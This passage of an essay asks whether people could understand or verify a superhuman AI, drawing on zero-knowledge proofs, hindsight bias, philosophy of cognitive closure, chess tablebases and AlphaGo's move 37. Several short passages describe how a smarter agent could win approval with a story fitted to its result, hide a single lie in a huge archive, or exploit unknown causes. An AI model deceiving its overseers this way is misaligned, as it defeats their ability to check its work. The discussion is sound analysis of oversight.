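So he can check that there is a difference even though he can't see it. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on other people's work, proved how much this kind of questioning can verify. By questioning a prover of unlimited ability, a checker with only polynomial time can verify any claim that a computer could settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computer took. This includes claims about who wins at chess on boards of any size, if the rules suitably limit the number of moves. In principle, then, a superhuman player could make a much weaker one almost certain that a move wins, without going through all the replies. Computer scientists believe that Shamir's result covers far more than NP, but they haven't proved that either.

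These methods work only for exactly stated claims, such as "83 divides 8,051", and not for claims like "this plan will be good for us".

### A proof that explains nothing

After twenty rounds, the color-blind man is almost certain that the balls are different, but he still doesn't know what red looks like, or even which ball is red. If his friend is honest, he can predict all her answers, since he knows whether he swapped the balls. He therefore learns from her answers only that she can see a difference.

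Computer scientists call this a zero-knowledge proof, because the checker becomes convinced that a claim is true but learns nothing else. In the 1980s Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson showed that every claim in NP has a proof of this kind if secure encryption is possible. Most computer scientists believe that it is, but this too is unproved.

Their method can be illustrated with a map. The prover claims that she can color it with three colors so that no two neighboring countries match. She colors it in secret and covers every country. The checker picks two neighbors and uncovers them, and sees two different colors. Then she swaps the colors around at random, so that every red country might become blue, and covers the map again for him to pick another pair. If she has no valid coloring, at least one pair of neighbors must match every time. On a map with 100 borders, he has at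 least a 1% chance of finding a matching pair in each round, so her chance of getting away with it for 1,000 rounds is at most

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 in 23,000.

Because she keeps changing the colors, he can't combine the pairs he has seen into a picture of the whole map.

A computer can turn the claim that a theorem has a formal proof of a certain length into a claim about coloring a map. A superhuman mathematician could therefore make us almost certain that a theorem was true without helping us at all to understand why. We might still be glad to have the theorem, for example if an engineer needed it to build a bridge.

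Even an ordinary check may explain very little. Multiplying 83 by 97 confirms that they are the factors of 8,051, but it doesn't help with any other number. It is more useful to notice that 8,051 is 49 less than 8,100, so that

8,051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7) × (90 + 7) = 83 × 97.

Someone who understands this can factor 9,991 in her head, because it is 100² − 3², or 97 × 103, while someone who only did the multiplication has to start again, trying to divide by 2, 3, 5 and so on. The first person can also see that the trick is quick only when the two factors are close together, so it wouldn't have helped much with 8,047, which is 13 × 619.

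### Hindsight

Unlike the color-blind man, who knows he hasn't learned what red looks like, people who hear an explanation of a past event may believe they understand it when they don't. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published experiments on how knowing an event's outcome affects people's judgment of it.

Fischhoff gave students short accounts of events that most of them knew little about, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The war could have ended in a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement or a stalemate without one. One group read the account without an ending. Four other groups read the same account, but he told each group that a different outcome had really happened. He then asked everyone how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account.

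On average, students who didn't know the ending gave a British victory a probability of 34%, while those who believed it had happened gave it 57%. The corresponding figures were 21% and 38% for a Gurkha victory, 32% and 48% for a stalemate without a settlement, and 12% and 27% for a stalemate with one. Since only one ending could be true, at least three of the four groups had heard a false one, yet they still rated it as more likely than students who didn't know the ending did. The ending they had heard also affected which facts in the account they judged relevant.

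In further experiments, Fischhoff told students an ending, then asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it, or as other students who hadn't heard it would. Their estimates still leaned towards the ending they knew, and they were largely unaware that it had affected them.

The students were judging how likely an outcome had been, which isn't quite the same as claiming to understand it. But one mistake could easily lead to the other. Douglas discusses an argument by the philosopher J. D. Trout that hindsight and overconfidence can by themselves produce a sense of understanding. Once we know what happened, we settle on an explanation, even if we'd never have thought of it beforehand. If a chess program wins with a strange move, a commentator can usually find reasons why the move was good, but if the program had lost, he might have found equally convincing reasons why it was bad.

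If a smarter agent wanted us to approve of something it had done, it might only have to give us a story that fitted the result. This is the main danger in claiming that we could understand such agents afterwards.

### The transfer test

A transfer test checks whether someone does better on new cases after receiving an explanation. The new position that a good teacher sets for the beginner is one example. Hindsight can't help the beginner with a new case, because she doesn't yet know how it turns out.

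Hempel quotes a passage from Galileo that shows the difference this can make. Gunners had found by experience that a cannon fires farthest when they aim it at 45°. Galileo's laws of motion explained why, and they also implied something that perhaps nobody had observed, which was that shots aimed equally far above and below 45° travel the same distance. In modern notation, a ball fired over level ground at speed *v* and angle *θ* lands at a distance of

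*v*² sin(2*θ*) / *g*,

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and air resistance is ignored. The distance is greatest at 45° and the same for 40° as for 50°. A gunner who had only memorized the best angle wouldn't know how those two shots compared, but one who understood the explanation could work it out.

A transfer test can also expose a bad explanation. If the friend's account of the bishop sacrifice is convincing but wrong, the beginner may enjoy it, but she won't do better in new positions. Douglas makes a similar point about Rudyard Kipling's story of how the leopard got its spots, which fits the leopard perfectly but doesn't lead to successful predictions about other animals.

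The friend has to choose the new cases carefully. Suppose he sets up twenty positions in which the beginner could give up a bishop. The sacrifice wins in ten of them and fails in the other ten, where the enemy king has a safe square to run to. If she has learned only to give up the bishop, she'll get half of them right, which is no better than chance. The friend should also compare her with beginners who have seen the same game without his explanation, since anyone may improve a little with practice.

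Somebody also has to know the right answers, which could be difficult if the ideas come from a superhuman agent. In chess, the program that produced the idea can play out each position and show who wins. In other fields, people might have to try the idea and wait to see what happens.

Passing the test doesn't prove understanding. The child who found square roots by subtracting odd numbers would pass if her teacher only asked about 64, 81 and 100, but she'd struggle with 50. Failing doesn't prove that someone can't understand, either, because they may have had a bad teacher or too little time.

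The transfer test does make a limited kind of prediction part of understanding. A beginner who understands the bishop sacrifice can predict that it will work in one position and fail in another. Popper's argument and Vinge's Principle don't rule this out, because she is working out the consequences of an idea she already has. She doesn't need to predict what new idea will appear in the program's play. She might get all twenty positions right and still lose her next game to a rook sacrifice that she didn't foresee and needs her friend to explain.

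## Whether superhuman intelligence differs in degree or in kind

A superhuman mind differs from ours only in degree if more time, more memory and better teaching would let us catch up, and in kind if they wouldn't. The beginner learned the bishop sacrifice from her friend, and she could presumably learn the rook sacrifice the same way. Deutsch thinks there is no limit to what we could learn this way, even from a superhuman mind. Vinge thought that lessons from a superhuman mind would eventually stop working, however patient the teacher.

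Vinge's best argument for a difference in kind was that running a dog's mind faster wouldn't give it human insights. Philosophers have made a more careful case that doesn't depend on machines.

### Minds that can't form the right idea

The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can't extend to understanding it. A monkey may be able to grasp things that a rat can't, and we can grasp things that a monkey can't, such as electrons. McGinn sees no reason to think that the series ends with us.

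He describes a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived. He calls it Humean, after David Hume, who thought human minds worked this way. Such a mind might notice that wet clothes dry on a line and wonder where the water goes. It could never find the answer, because that involves molecules too small to see. Evaporation would always puzzle it, even though evaporation isn't mysterious in itself.

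Deutsch's charge of supernaturalism doesn't apply here, because McGinn's closed theories are ordinary scientific ones that a differently built mind might find easy.

McGinn thinks we are in the Humean mind's position when we ask how the brain produces consciousness. He argues that some natural property of the brain must be responsible, but that we cannot form a concept of it. If we look inward, we find experiences but no sign of how they depend on the brain, and if we look at the brain, we find only cells. He admits that centuries of failure are "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive".

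The psychologist and philosopher Jerry Fodor argued for limits in general, without picking out a particular problem. Any mind that can learn must have some structure to begin with, since bricks have none and learn nothing, and he couldn't see how a mind could have a structure without its restricting what the mind could think. He also believed that people are born with all their basic concepts and get new ones only by combining those. Nothing guarantees that the concepts a true science needs are among them. (This would mean that Aristotle was born with the makings of the concept of a proton, which most people find hard to believe.)

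In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, the linguist Noam Chomsky (2014) considers the existence of such limits a truism. The genes that let us grow arms and legs also prevent us from growing wings, and he expects minds to be limited in the same way. Rats never learn a maze that depends on prime numbers, such as one requiring right turns at the second, third, fifth and seventh junctions, however long they train. Ants and bees navigate in ways that we can match only with instruments. Chomsky cites Deutsch's book as a recent example of refusal to accept the truism.

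### A structure isn't always a limit

Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, accepts that our biology restricts how we think but denies that it must restrict what we can think about. He imagines two creatures that locate points on a surface. One uses a pair of coordinates. The other divides the surface into squares, then divides the square containing the point into smaller ones, and so on. Each might be unable to think in the other's way, yet both can locate any point as exactly as they like.

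Decimal numerals also have a definite structure, and they can represent every whole number. So Fodor was wrong if he thought that a definite structure always leaves something out. But no decimal with finitely many digits is exactly a third. The same structure can be complete for one purpose and incomplete for another, and we can't tell which just from knowing that it exists. Vlerick claims only that some things may be beyond us, and that nobody can establish that they are by pointing out that brains evolved.

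Vlerick also complains that believers in cognitive closure look only at the unaided mind. McGinn compared our mental weaknesses to our inability to fly and said we shouldn't even try to fly, but Vlerick points out that we do fly, in airplanes. McGinn could answer that a computer doesn't help someone who lacks the right kind of idea, but Vlerick thinks that tools change how people reason as well as how fast. Before Einstein, someone could have argued, as Vlerick says Kant did, that people can only think of space and time as separate and absolute. With enough mathematics, people learned to think of them differently.

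McGinn conjectures that we understand things by finding their basic parts and the rules for combining them, as we do with words in a sentence or lines in geometry. An idea that couldn't be broken into parts would then be closed to us. Writing things down or working in groups wouldn't help, because these methods also break a problem into pieces. That would be a difference in kind, and it is more definite than anything Vinge offered. Vlerick doubts that all human understanding works this way, citing economics and epidemiology, which rely heavily on statistics. Nobody has produced an example of an idea without parts, but if McGinn is right, we shouldn't expect one.

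### Having a theory without finding it natural

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argue that McGinn conflates two kinds of failure: being unable to produce a true theory of something, and producing one but never being able to grasp it intuitively. McGinn claims that we cannot reach the theory of consciousness, but he mostly describes how bewildering the problem feels.

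Their example of a theory without an intuitive grip is quantum mechanics, according to which a particle can be in two places at once. Perhaps nobody will ever find this natural, but physicists can still use Schrödinger's equation to correctly describe how particles behave. Conversely, you can have an excellent grasp of Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the sun goes round the earth, and be wrong about the sun.

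Chomsky's account of the history of physics supports the distinction. Galileo and his successors thought a theory was intelligible only if a craftsman could in principle build a machine that worked as the theory said, with one part pushing another. Gravity fails this test because it acts across empty space. Newton called this "so great an Absurdity" that no competent thinker could believe it, and he looked for a mechanism for the rest of his life. Later physicists stopped looking and, according to Chomsky, lowered their aim from making the world intelligible to finding an intelligible theory of it.

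Chomsky concludes that Newton reached a limit of human understanding. Vlerick and Boudry would say the limit can't have been important, since physics went on so well afterwards. I think both can be right, but Vlerick and Boudry's point matters more for judging a smarter agent. Physicists routinely pass transfer tests in quantum mechanics by predicting the results of experiments nobody has done. If we felt about a superhuman agent's theories as physicists do about quantum mechanics, we'd be uncomfortable but could still apply them to new cases.

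We can do without the feeling that a theory makes sense, but only if we know how to use it. The Conversation's *Human intelligence* gives the example of the supercomputer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, whose answer to the ultimate question of life, the universe and everything is 42. The answer may be correct, but nobody knows what it means. Vlerick and Boudry wouldn't count this as understanding, because they require a connected set of ideas that bears on the facts.

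### The monkey isn't baffled

In *The Brain and its Boundaries*, a review of McGinn's work, Dennett (1991) is unimpressed by the kind of comparison people often make when they say a superhuman mind would be to us as we are to apes. A monkey can't understand the answer to a question about electrons, but it can't understand the question either: "The monkey isn't baffled, not even a little bit." We do understand the questions about consciousness, as McGinn himself shows by explaining them well. Dennett therefore asks for an example of a creature that definitely understands a question but could never understand the answer.

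It's hard to think of a real mind that can ask a question but could never understand the answer. McGinn's Humean mind is invented, and children who ask questions beyond their years usually grow into the answers. On this view, apes differ from us in kind rather than degree, because they lack something we have in full, a language in which we can ask about anything we can mention and learn from the reply.

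Dennett goes further and argues from a view that Chomsky and Fodor themselves hold, that people can understand an unlimited number of sentences. He asks why we couldn't then understand the sentences that best state the answers. But a person can follow a sentence's grammar without understanding its meaning. Most people would need a course in topology to understand the true sentence "Every compact Hausdorff space is normal", even though it is short and its grammar is ordinary. The dispute is over whether people could always learn enough to understand the sentences that state the answers.

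Dennett's reply to McGinn is less reassuring about superhuman minds than about consciousness. If a mind that is closed to a subject misses the questions as well as the answers, we wouldn't notice our own closure, just as the monkey doesn't notice its own.

The physicist David Wolpert (2022) takes this possibility seriously in an essay on what we can know about things we can't imagine. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, can never grasp the notion of a question, and he asks whether something equally basic might be beyond us. He admires what language has done for human thought but calls language "horribly limited". Since people formulate mathematics in language, he suspects that mathematics may be limited too. We seem able to describe much of reality, but we wouldn't know if we had left out a part we couldn't conceive of. The astronomer Arthur Eddington had made a similar point about a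 man who fishes with a two-inch mesh and concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long.

Wolpert also counts every other species as evidence, because all of them have limits that are obvious to us. I don't find this very persuasive. No other species has open-ended language or writing, which Deutsch thinks made the difference. Someone who had seen only Roman numerals might have concluded that any way of writing numbers must become hopelessly long for large ones, and he'd have been wrong about a system invented later. But Eddington's fisherman is a warning against the opposite argument, that we can understand everything because we have understood so much.

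If a superhuman agent worked among us, we would at least see results that we couldn't explain. According to the Santa Fe Institute, where Wolpert works, he ends by suggesting that we might escape our limits through contact with an alien intelligence or through a hyper-computer that investigates what its builders can't comprehend. Either might reveal that we had missed something, but we would still have to understand what it found.

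### The missing step in Deutsch's argument

It is tempting to argue from computational universality to Deutsch's conclusion as follows:

1. A person with enough time and paper can run any program.
2. When any mind understands something, it does so by running some program.
3. So a person with enough time and paper can understand whatever any mind can.

The conclusion doesn't follow. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle described a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a rulebook for answering Chinese messages. By following the rules, he sends out sensible replies without knowing what they say. Searle wanted to show that running a program doesn't make a computer understand anything, which is a separate dispute. Many of his critics answered that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese, even though the man doesn't.

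That answer doesn't help Deutsch. Suppose a clerk works through the program of a superhuman mind with pencil and paper. If anything in his office then understands the superhuman ideas, it is a second superhuman mind, implemented by the paper and the clerk's labor. The clerk himself understands no more than he did before, although he can now exchange written messages with that mind.

To get from running to understanding, Deutsch needs another premise, about learning. It could be put like this. For every explanation *E* there is a chain of ideas,

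*e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ = *E*,

in which people already understand the first, and anyone who understands the ideas so far can learn the next. A course in topology is a chain of this kind. If there is one for every explanation, people are universal explainers. If some explanation has none, they are cognitively closed to it.

Computational universality doesn't supply this premise, as Deutsch's own example of the chimpanzee shows. He thought its brain was probably big enough to understand quantum computation, but he proposed to give it that understanding through surgery rather than teaching. So a brain can have room for an idea that it can't be taught. Our brains might likewise have room for superhuman ideas that we could never learn. To rule this out, Deutsch has to rely on his guess about the jump to universality.

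*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence*, a 2025 critique of Deutsch, objects that universality is an idealization. No real machine has unlimited memory, and two computers that could both run any program in theory may differ enormously in what they get done. The critique argues that Deutsch confuses what people could grasp in theory with what they can grasp in practice. It also rejects his proposal to enlarge our brains, arguing that radical enlargement would create a kind of intelligence different from the human one.

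The point about memory is right, but it shows only a difference in degree. Whether the objection to enlargement succeeds depends on what the new parts do. A diary enlarges our memory, and nobody thinks that keeping one makes you a different kind of being. Similarly, an implant that only added memory and speed would let its owner follow the same chain of reasoning further. But if she needed the implant to take a step that no teaching could help her take, that would be a difference in kind, and Deutsch would be wrong.

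### Evidence of a limit

We might learn that there was an idea we couldn't grasp, just as the color-blind man learned that his friend could see a difference he couldn't.

Suppose that several superhuman machines, built by different people, all use a certain idea. They can teach it to one another in minutes, and any machine that learns it does much better on new problems. People study it for fifty years, with many teachers and every aid anyone can think of, but they never do better than chance on the new problems. Suppose also that copies of human minds, run at a million times normal speed with unlimited notes, do no better.

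Deutsch could still say, as he does about prehistory, that people had the ability and something else was holding them back. But this would become harder to believe the longer they kept failing. The failure of the fast copies would be especially hard for him to explain, because it couldn't be due to a shortage of time or memory. So people could have good evidence, though not proof, that they weren't universal explainers.

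Nobody has any such evidence today. Large differences in what people manage to learn don't provide it, because someone who gives up on relativity after a month may lack interest, a good teacher or the necessary school mathematics. These differences do make it hard to believe that everyone could learn everything in a normal lifetime, but Deutsch's argument doesn't depend on that claim.

### The air conditioner

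A plan can also baffle us simply because it relies on facts we don't know. Arbital's *Strong uncontainability* gives the example of someone from the tenth century trying to work out how people in the twentieth might cool their houses. He could reasonably suggest building in a cooler place or diverting a stream through the living room, but he couldn't suggest an air conditioner. Even if he imagined its exact blueprint, he wouldn't expect it to cool anything.

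An agent is strongly uncontainable if it can use plans that work through causes we don't know how to model. We could hear the exact plan beforehand and still not expect it to succeed, unless someone also told us the background facts. This goes beyond Vingean unpredictability. The beginner couldn't have found the bishop sacrifice, but if someone had shown her all six moves in advance, she could have seen that they ended in checkmate.

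Air conditioners aren't hard to explain. The machine compresses a gas, which makes it hot, and lets it lose that heat outdoors. Then it lets the gas expand, which makes it colder than the room. Our visitor could feel the barrel of a bicycle pump get warm as he used it, and he might understand the rest within a few weeks. He'd have to take more on trust about electricity, but a waterwheel could drive the compressor instead. Arbital's entry notes that the people of both centuries belong to the same species. The air conditioner is therefore a case like Mark Twain's and doesn't support the goldfish comparison.

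The entry leaves open whether a superhuman machine would also have powers that nobody could explain to us even after we had seen them at work, just as nobody could explain an air conditioner to a chimpanzee that came across one. The entry doesn't count it as understanding if we only simulate on paper another mind that understands those powers, as the clerk did.

Even where teaching would work, it has to come at the right time and from someone we can trust. The visitor can test what he hears about pumps, most simply by turning on the air conditioner and standing in front of it. But if an agent proposes a plan that people can carry out only once, and they can check the facts it relies on only by carrying it out, they have to take the agent's word. They may prefer a worse plan that they can check.

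People also have to know that there is a plan before they can ask about it. Suppose a tenth-century lord wants to keep his rival's house uncomfortably hot. He puts guards on the stream but lets a man through the gate with an air conditioner, which looks to him like a strange metal box. A physicist could explain the mistake afterwards, and the lord might understand it perfectly.

How much this should worry us depends on the domain. A chess novice can't imagine all of a program's tactics, but, as Arbital notes, she knows that it won't knock over the board. Chemists know the rules of their domain precisely and know where those rules come from. We understand human psychology much less well, and the tricks that people have already found for influencing one another were often surprising. A careful person would therefore expect more unpleasant surprises from a machine's attempts at persuasion than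 from its chemistry.

### Explanations that have to be complete

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Yampolskiy claims that advanced AI couldn't accurately explain some of its decisions, and that people couldn't understand some of the accurate explanations it did give. His example is a neural network that uses a hundred facts about an applicant to decide whether to approve a mortgage. A list of all hundred facts and their weights would be exact but useless to the applicant. She would understand an explanation that gave only the two most important facts, but it would leave out the other 98, which also counted, and the decision might have been different based on those two alone.

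His argument depends on requiring explanations to be "100% accurate", meaning that they leave out nothing relevant. We rarely ask for that. The applicant may only want to know what she could have done differently. If the network would have approved her with £5,000 less debt, that answer is true and useful. The friend's account of the bishop sacrifice also left out most of the program's calculation. A short explanation can mislead, but then we can ask for a fuller explanation of the part that misled us.

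Yampolskiy supports his claim with an argument about compression. There are 2ᴺ strings of *N* binary digits but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings, counting the empty one, so no method can shorten them all without losing information. By the same count, no method can shorten even one in 500 of them by ten digits or more. If a decision were like a random string, no exact account of it could be shorter than the full record.

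Decisions usually aren't like random strings, and a very long calculation can have a very short explanation. For example, if two opposite corners are cut off a chessboard, the remaining 62 squares can't be covered with 31 dominoes that each cover two neighboring squares. A computer that simply tried one arrangement after another would have to go through a great many to establish this. The short explanation is that each domino covers one black square and one white square, but opposite corners are the same color, so the board now has 32 squares of one color and 30 of the other. The same explanation works for a board of 1,000 by 1,000 squares. Deutsch's followers can hope that a superhuman mind's long explanations will also have short versions, but the counting argument about strings shows that this isn't guaranteed in every case.

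Some of Yampolskiy's other arguments are weaker. He argues from Gödel's theorem that some decisions have no explanation. The theorem shows that any consistent set of axioms of the usual kind for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. But a machine restricted to the same axioms couldn't prove those truths either, so the theorem doesn't distinguish its mind from ours. He also predicts that nobody could understand a concept that required an IQ above 250, because nobody has scored that high. But IQ scores compare people with each other. On the usual scale, 250 is ten standard deviations above average, which about one person in 10²³ would reach if scores followed a bell curve, so it isn't a level of difficulty that anyone has measured.

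Yampolskiy's point about memory is stronger. People can hold about seven things in mind at once, and a machine might hold a trillion. We partly get around this limit by packing more into each one. Anyone who knows some history can remember the digits 14921776 as two dates instead of eight numbers, and a word like "inflation" packs in much more. But it takes time to learn what to pack together. Yampolskiy concedes that, given infinite time, people might in theory comprehend what they can't in practice. This makes the gap he describes one of degree, though he'd say it is so large that the distinction doesn't matter.

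### A million pages a day

Vinge imagined a prisoner who thought a million times faster than his masters. Such an agent would do about 2,700 years of thinking in one of our days. Suppose that all its thoughts were of a human kind, so that anyone could follow any of them with enough preparation. If it wrote a single page about each day of its own time, it would still give us a million pages for each of our days.

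Someone who read 300 pages a day would need about nine years to read the first day's work, even without stopping to think about it. She would still be better off than a goldfish, but perhaps only slightly if she had to make a decision that week.

The universalist's natural reply is that she shouldn't read it alone. Vlerick points out that scientists divide their work among many people and across generations, so that even Einstein didn't start from nothing. About 3,300 readers could get through the million pages in a day. If each of them summarized her 300 pages in one, a dozen more people could read those summaries the next day and condense them again. On the third day the person in charge would receive 12 pages. (By then the agent would have thought for another 8,000 years or so, unless somebody had switched it off.)

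Each of those 12 pages would have to summarize more than 80,000 pages. This can work well if the material divides into parts that people can understand separately. The engineers who design an airliner's wings don't need to know much about its engines, as long as each team keeps to agreed weights and forces. Summarizing works badly if an important step depends on details from all over the archive, because each reader will see only one of those details and leave it out as unimportant. Another machine could make better summaries much faster, but then people would have to trust that machine, and they'd have the same questions about it.

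So "comprehensible in principle" doesn't mean that anyone will comprehend the whole thing in time. It does still have one practical use, which is that people can check samples. Suppose that 1% of the pages contain a serious mistake or a lie, and a reader who can recognize one examines 300 pages chosen at random. Her chance of missing every bad page is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

She therefore has a good chance of discovering that something is wrong by reading a tiny part of the archive. But a clever liar would need only one bad page in the million, and she would have a 0.03% chance of finding it.

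Sampling also requires that the reader can understand a page without first reading thousands of others. A page from the middle of a calculus textbook makes little sense to someone who hasn't read the beginning, and an agent that has been thinking for 2,700 years may have invented many new subjects. The reader might need months to learn one of them before she could judge a page about it. If the agent's mind differed from ours in kind, there might be pages she could never judge, however long she studied.

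## What chess and Go players have learned from superhuman programs

Chess and Go players have something close to an archive written by a superhuman mind. For years they have studied moves by programs that can beat all of them, with agreed rules, complete records and as much time as they wanted. Their experience gives us the best measurements so far of how often people can predict a smarter agent's actions and how much of its play they can come to understand.

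### How often people choose the engine's move

A chess engine is a program that chooses moves. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who also investigates cheating at chess, has measured how often people choose the same move as a strong engine. In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, he and Haworth compared moves that people had played in tournaments with the evaluations of engines that searched deeply enough to outplay the best humans. They left out the first eight moves of each game, which players often know by heart, and positions where one side was far ahead.

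Players have Elo ratings, which go up when they win and down when they lose. An ordinary club player might have a rating of 1600, and the world's best are around 2800. Very roughly, club players choose the engine's top-ranked move somewhat more than 40% of the time, and the best players somewhat less than 60%. That's a small difference, given that by the Elo formula the 2800 player should score about 999 points in 1,000 games against the 1600 player.

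One of the formulas that Regan and Haworth tested helps to explain this. If *p*₀ is the chance that a player chooses the engine's favorite move, the chance that she chooses some other move is

*p* = *p*₀ᵃ, where *a* = exp((*d*/*s*)ᶜ).

Here *d* is how much worse the engine rates the other move, in pawns. The player's sensitivity, *s*, is lower for someone who notices smaller differences, and her consistency, *c*, is higher for someone who rarely makes a gross mistake. All the chances must add up to 1.

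Suppose a player has three legal moves, and the engine rates the second a tenth of a pawn worse than the first and the third a whole pawn worse. If *s* is 0.1 and *c* is 0.5, she plays the best move 67% of the time, the second 33% of the time, and the third about once in 14,000 times. A weaker player with an *s* of 0.2 plays the best move nearly as often, 62% of the time, but she plays the third move about once in 94 times, which is about 150 times as often as the stronger player. The weaker player loses because of her rare serious mistakes, which hardly affect how often she matches the engine.

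Investigators can use match rates to look for cheats, a practical use of Vinge's Principle. Someone who keeps finding the engine's moves is either playing about as well as the engine or getting help from one. The New York Times' *Chess Players Whose Moves Most Matched Computers* (2012) printed Regan's list of the closest matches from more than 2,500 performances in open tournaments. Sébastien Feller, who topped the list, had been accused of cheating at another event. The newspaper warned that players on the list hadn't necessarily cheated, and some games do contain many moves that are easy to find.

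Players in tournaments aren't trying to predict an engine, so these figures may understate how well they could predict one. The figures also depend on the engine. Regan later compared the moves people played in 726,120 positions with the choices of four programs, and even programs of similar strength often prefer different moves. A person could learn to predict one program very well and still be wrong about another.

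### Perfect play without reasons

A match rate measures how well people predict an engine, but not how well they can understand it. The hardest test of understanding in chess is the endgame tablebase, which gives the result of perfect play for every position with only a few pieces. A player can use it to find the best move.

To build a tablebase, a computer works backwards. It starts with all the positions in which Black is in checkmate, and marks every position from which White can reach one of them in a single move. Then it marks the positions in which every move Black has leads to a marked one, and repeats these two steps until it finds no more. Players can now look up any position with up to seven pieces, including the kings. *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, a post by revoof on the chess site Lichess, announced the first free set, which covers more than 400 trillion positions.

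The beginner can look up a winning move in a second, but the tablebase contains no explanation of why the move wins. For some endings, people can work out the reasons themselves. King and pawn against king has at most 196,608 positions, counting mirror images as the same, and a few rules cover nearly all of them, so a player who knows the rules doesn't need the tablebase. For example, if White's king gets to the sixth row ahead of its pawn, White wins no matter whose turn it is, unless the pawn is at the edge of the board.

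The ending of queen against rook turned out to be harder to win than people thought. ChessBase's *How God plays chess* describes how Ken Thompson built a tablebase for this ending and invited strong players, including the American champion Walter Browne, to beat it with the queen. They told him it was quite easy, then failed repeatedly. Human defenders usually keep the rook close to their king, but the computer moved it away whenever that delayed defeat longer.

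Browne studied the ending. In a later attempt, he started from a position that can be won in 31 moves with perfect play, and he captured the rook on his fiftieth move. That was just in time, because a player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. His play was still imperfect, but he had gained real understanding, since the position was new to him and the defense was optimal.

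Two bishops against a knight was harder still. Most experts had believed that the side with the knight could usually draw by setting up a defense near a corner. In 1983 Thompson used a computer to prove that the bishops generally win, though it can take up to 66 moves. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, wanted to know whether a person could master this ending by studying it. John Roycroft, a leading authority on composed endgame positions, agreed to try. He studied material from the database and then played against its perfect defense. He came to recognize the main stages of the win but didn't master the ending, as he reported in "Expert Against Oracle" in 1988.

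Roycroft's failure is some evidence that the ending is difficult, but not that people can't master it. He was only one person, and he had no teacher because nobody understood the ending yet. John Nunn, a grandmaster with a doctorate in mathematics, had more success with databases. Nunn (1993) described how to use them to correct old theory, look for rules that work in many positions but not all, and reduce simple positions to something a player could memorize.

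He gave special importance to mutual zugzwangs, positions in which either player would be better off if it were the other's turn. If the beginner knows that White wins a certain position only when Black has to move, she can understand that White's king takes a strange detour to lose a move, so that the same position comes up again with Black to play. A short list of such positions can explain many moves that look pointless.

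Nunn applied these methods to one ending after another in a series of books that began with *Secrets of Rook Endings* in 1992, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *John Nunn*. Another book in the series, published in 1994, explained how to play two endings, queen against rook and two bishops against knight. Thompson had solved the two-bishop ending eleven years earlier.

Nobody has done this for the longest wins. In 2000 Thompson and Peter Karrer found a mate in 262 moves with a rook and knight against two knights. Programmers at Lomonosov Moscow State University later found one in 549 moves (1,097 counting both sides), with a queen and pawn against a rook, bishop and knight. A chess writer who published the whole sequence thought it contained at least a thousand moves he could never understand. The kings wander all over the board, and Black's pieces look freer after 400 moves than they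 did after 200.

The same writer set out the positions after 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 moves and asked whether a person could at least put them in order. There are 120 possible orders, so a random guess has a 1 in 120 chance of being right. He thought all five looked equally far from a win.

Such play may be hard to follow because there is nothing in it to understand. Perhaps the moves work only because thousands of separate details happen to fit together, and no explanation is much shorter than the table itself. In that case a superhuman mind would have to look the moves up too, and our failure to follow them wouldn't show that it understood more than we do. Guy Haworth, who keeps a record of these longest wins, hopes that someone will eventually explain them in terms of chess principles.

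### Michie's human window

Michie thought that the trouble with tablebases would also arise outside chess. A machine can solve a problem by looking up the answer in a huge store, as a tablebase does, or by doing a huge amount of calculation, as Deep Blue did. People can't follow either method for long. They can follow methods that rely on a moderate number of familiar patterns and a little calculation, and Michie called the range of such methods the human window.

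He worried about computers in places such as power stations and air traffic control, where people have to take over when something goes wrong. If the machine works outside the human window, its operators may have perfect records of what it did and still not know what to do next. He wanted designers to make sure from the start that people could follow a system, even if this made it less efficient.

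In 1988 Michie proposed three standards for judging programs that learn. The weak standard requires only that a program improve with experience. The strong standard also requires it to write down what it has learned in explicit form. The highest, ultra-strong, requires that a person get better at the task by studying what the program has written. This is a test of transfer from a program to a person, which a printed tablebase would fail.

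In *Beneficial and harmful explanatory machine learning* (2021), Ai, Muggleton and colleagues tested whether rules learned by a program could help people play simple two-player games. Compared with people who learned on their own, those who received the program's rules played significantly better when the rules were simple enough to meet limits the researchers had set in advance, and significantly worse when the rules were too complex.

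An accurate explanation can do harm if it gives someone a procedure too long for them to follow. They may lose their place, and they may also give up a rougher method that had worked fairly well. To help people understand it, a superhuman agent would have to gauge how much they could take in, as a good teacher does.

### Move 37

The most famous surprising move by a machine came in Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. AlphaGo had learned to predict the moves of good human players, then improved by playing against itself.

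AlphaGo played its 37th move in the second game on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's stones. Go players usually consider the third line good for taking territory along the edge and the fourth good for building influence towards the center. Pressing down from the fifth line lets the opponent take territory on the fourth, which seemed too generous. Fan Hui, the European champion, who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo five months earlier, said it wasn't a human move. After thinking about it for a while, he called it beautiful. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply and lost the game.

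DeepMind's researchers looked up AlphaGo's calculations and found that the part of it that predicted human play had estimated a chance of about 1 in 10,000 that a strong human would play the move. This estimate didn't measure how good the move was or how likely AlphaGo was to choose it. AlphaGo then searched ahead and found that the move led to better positions than the alternatives.

Commentators later explained that the territory Lee gained was worth less than they had assumed, and that the stone reduced his prospects in the center while helping AlphaGo's stones elsewhere. Any Go player can follow this explanation, but it doesn't provide a rule for when to play on the fifth line, and people came up with it after they knew AlphaGo had won.

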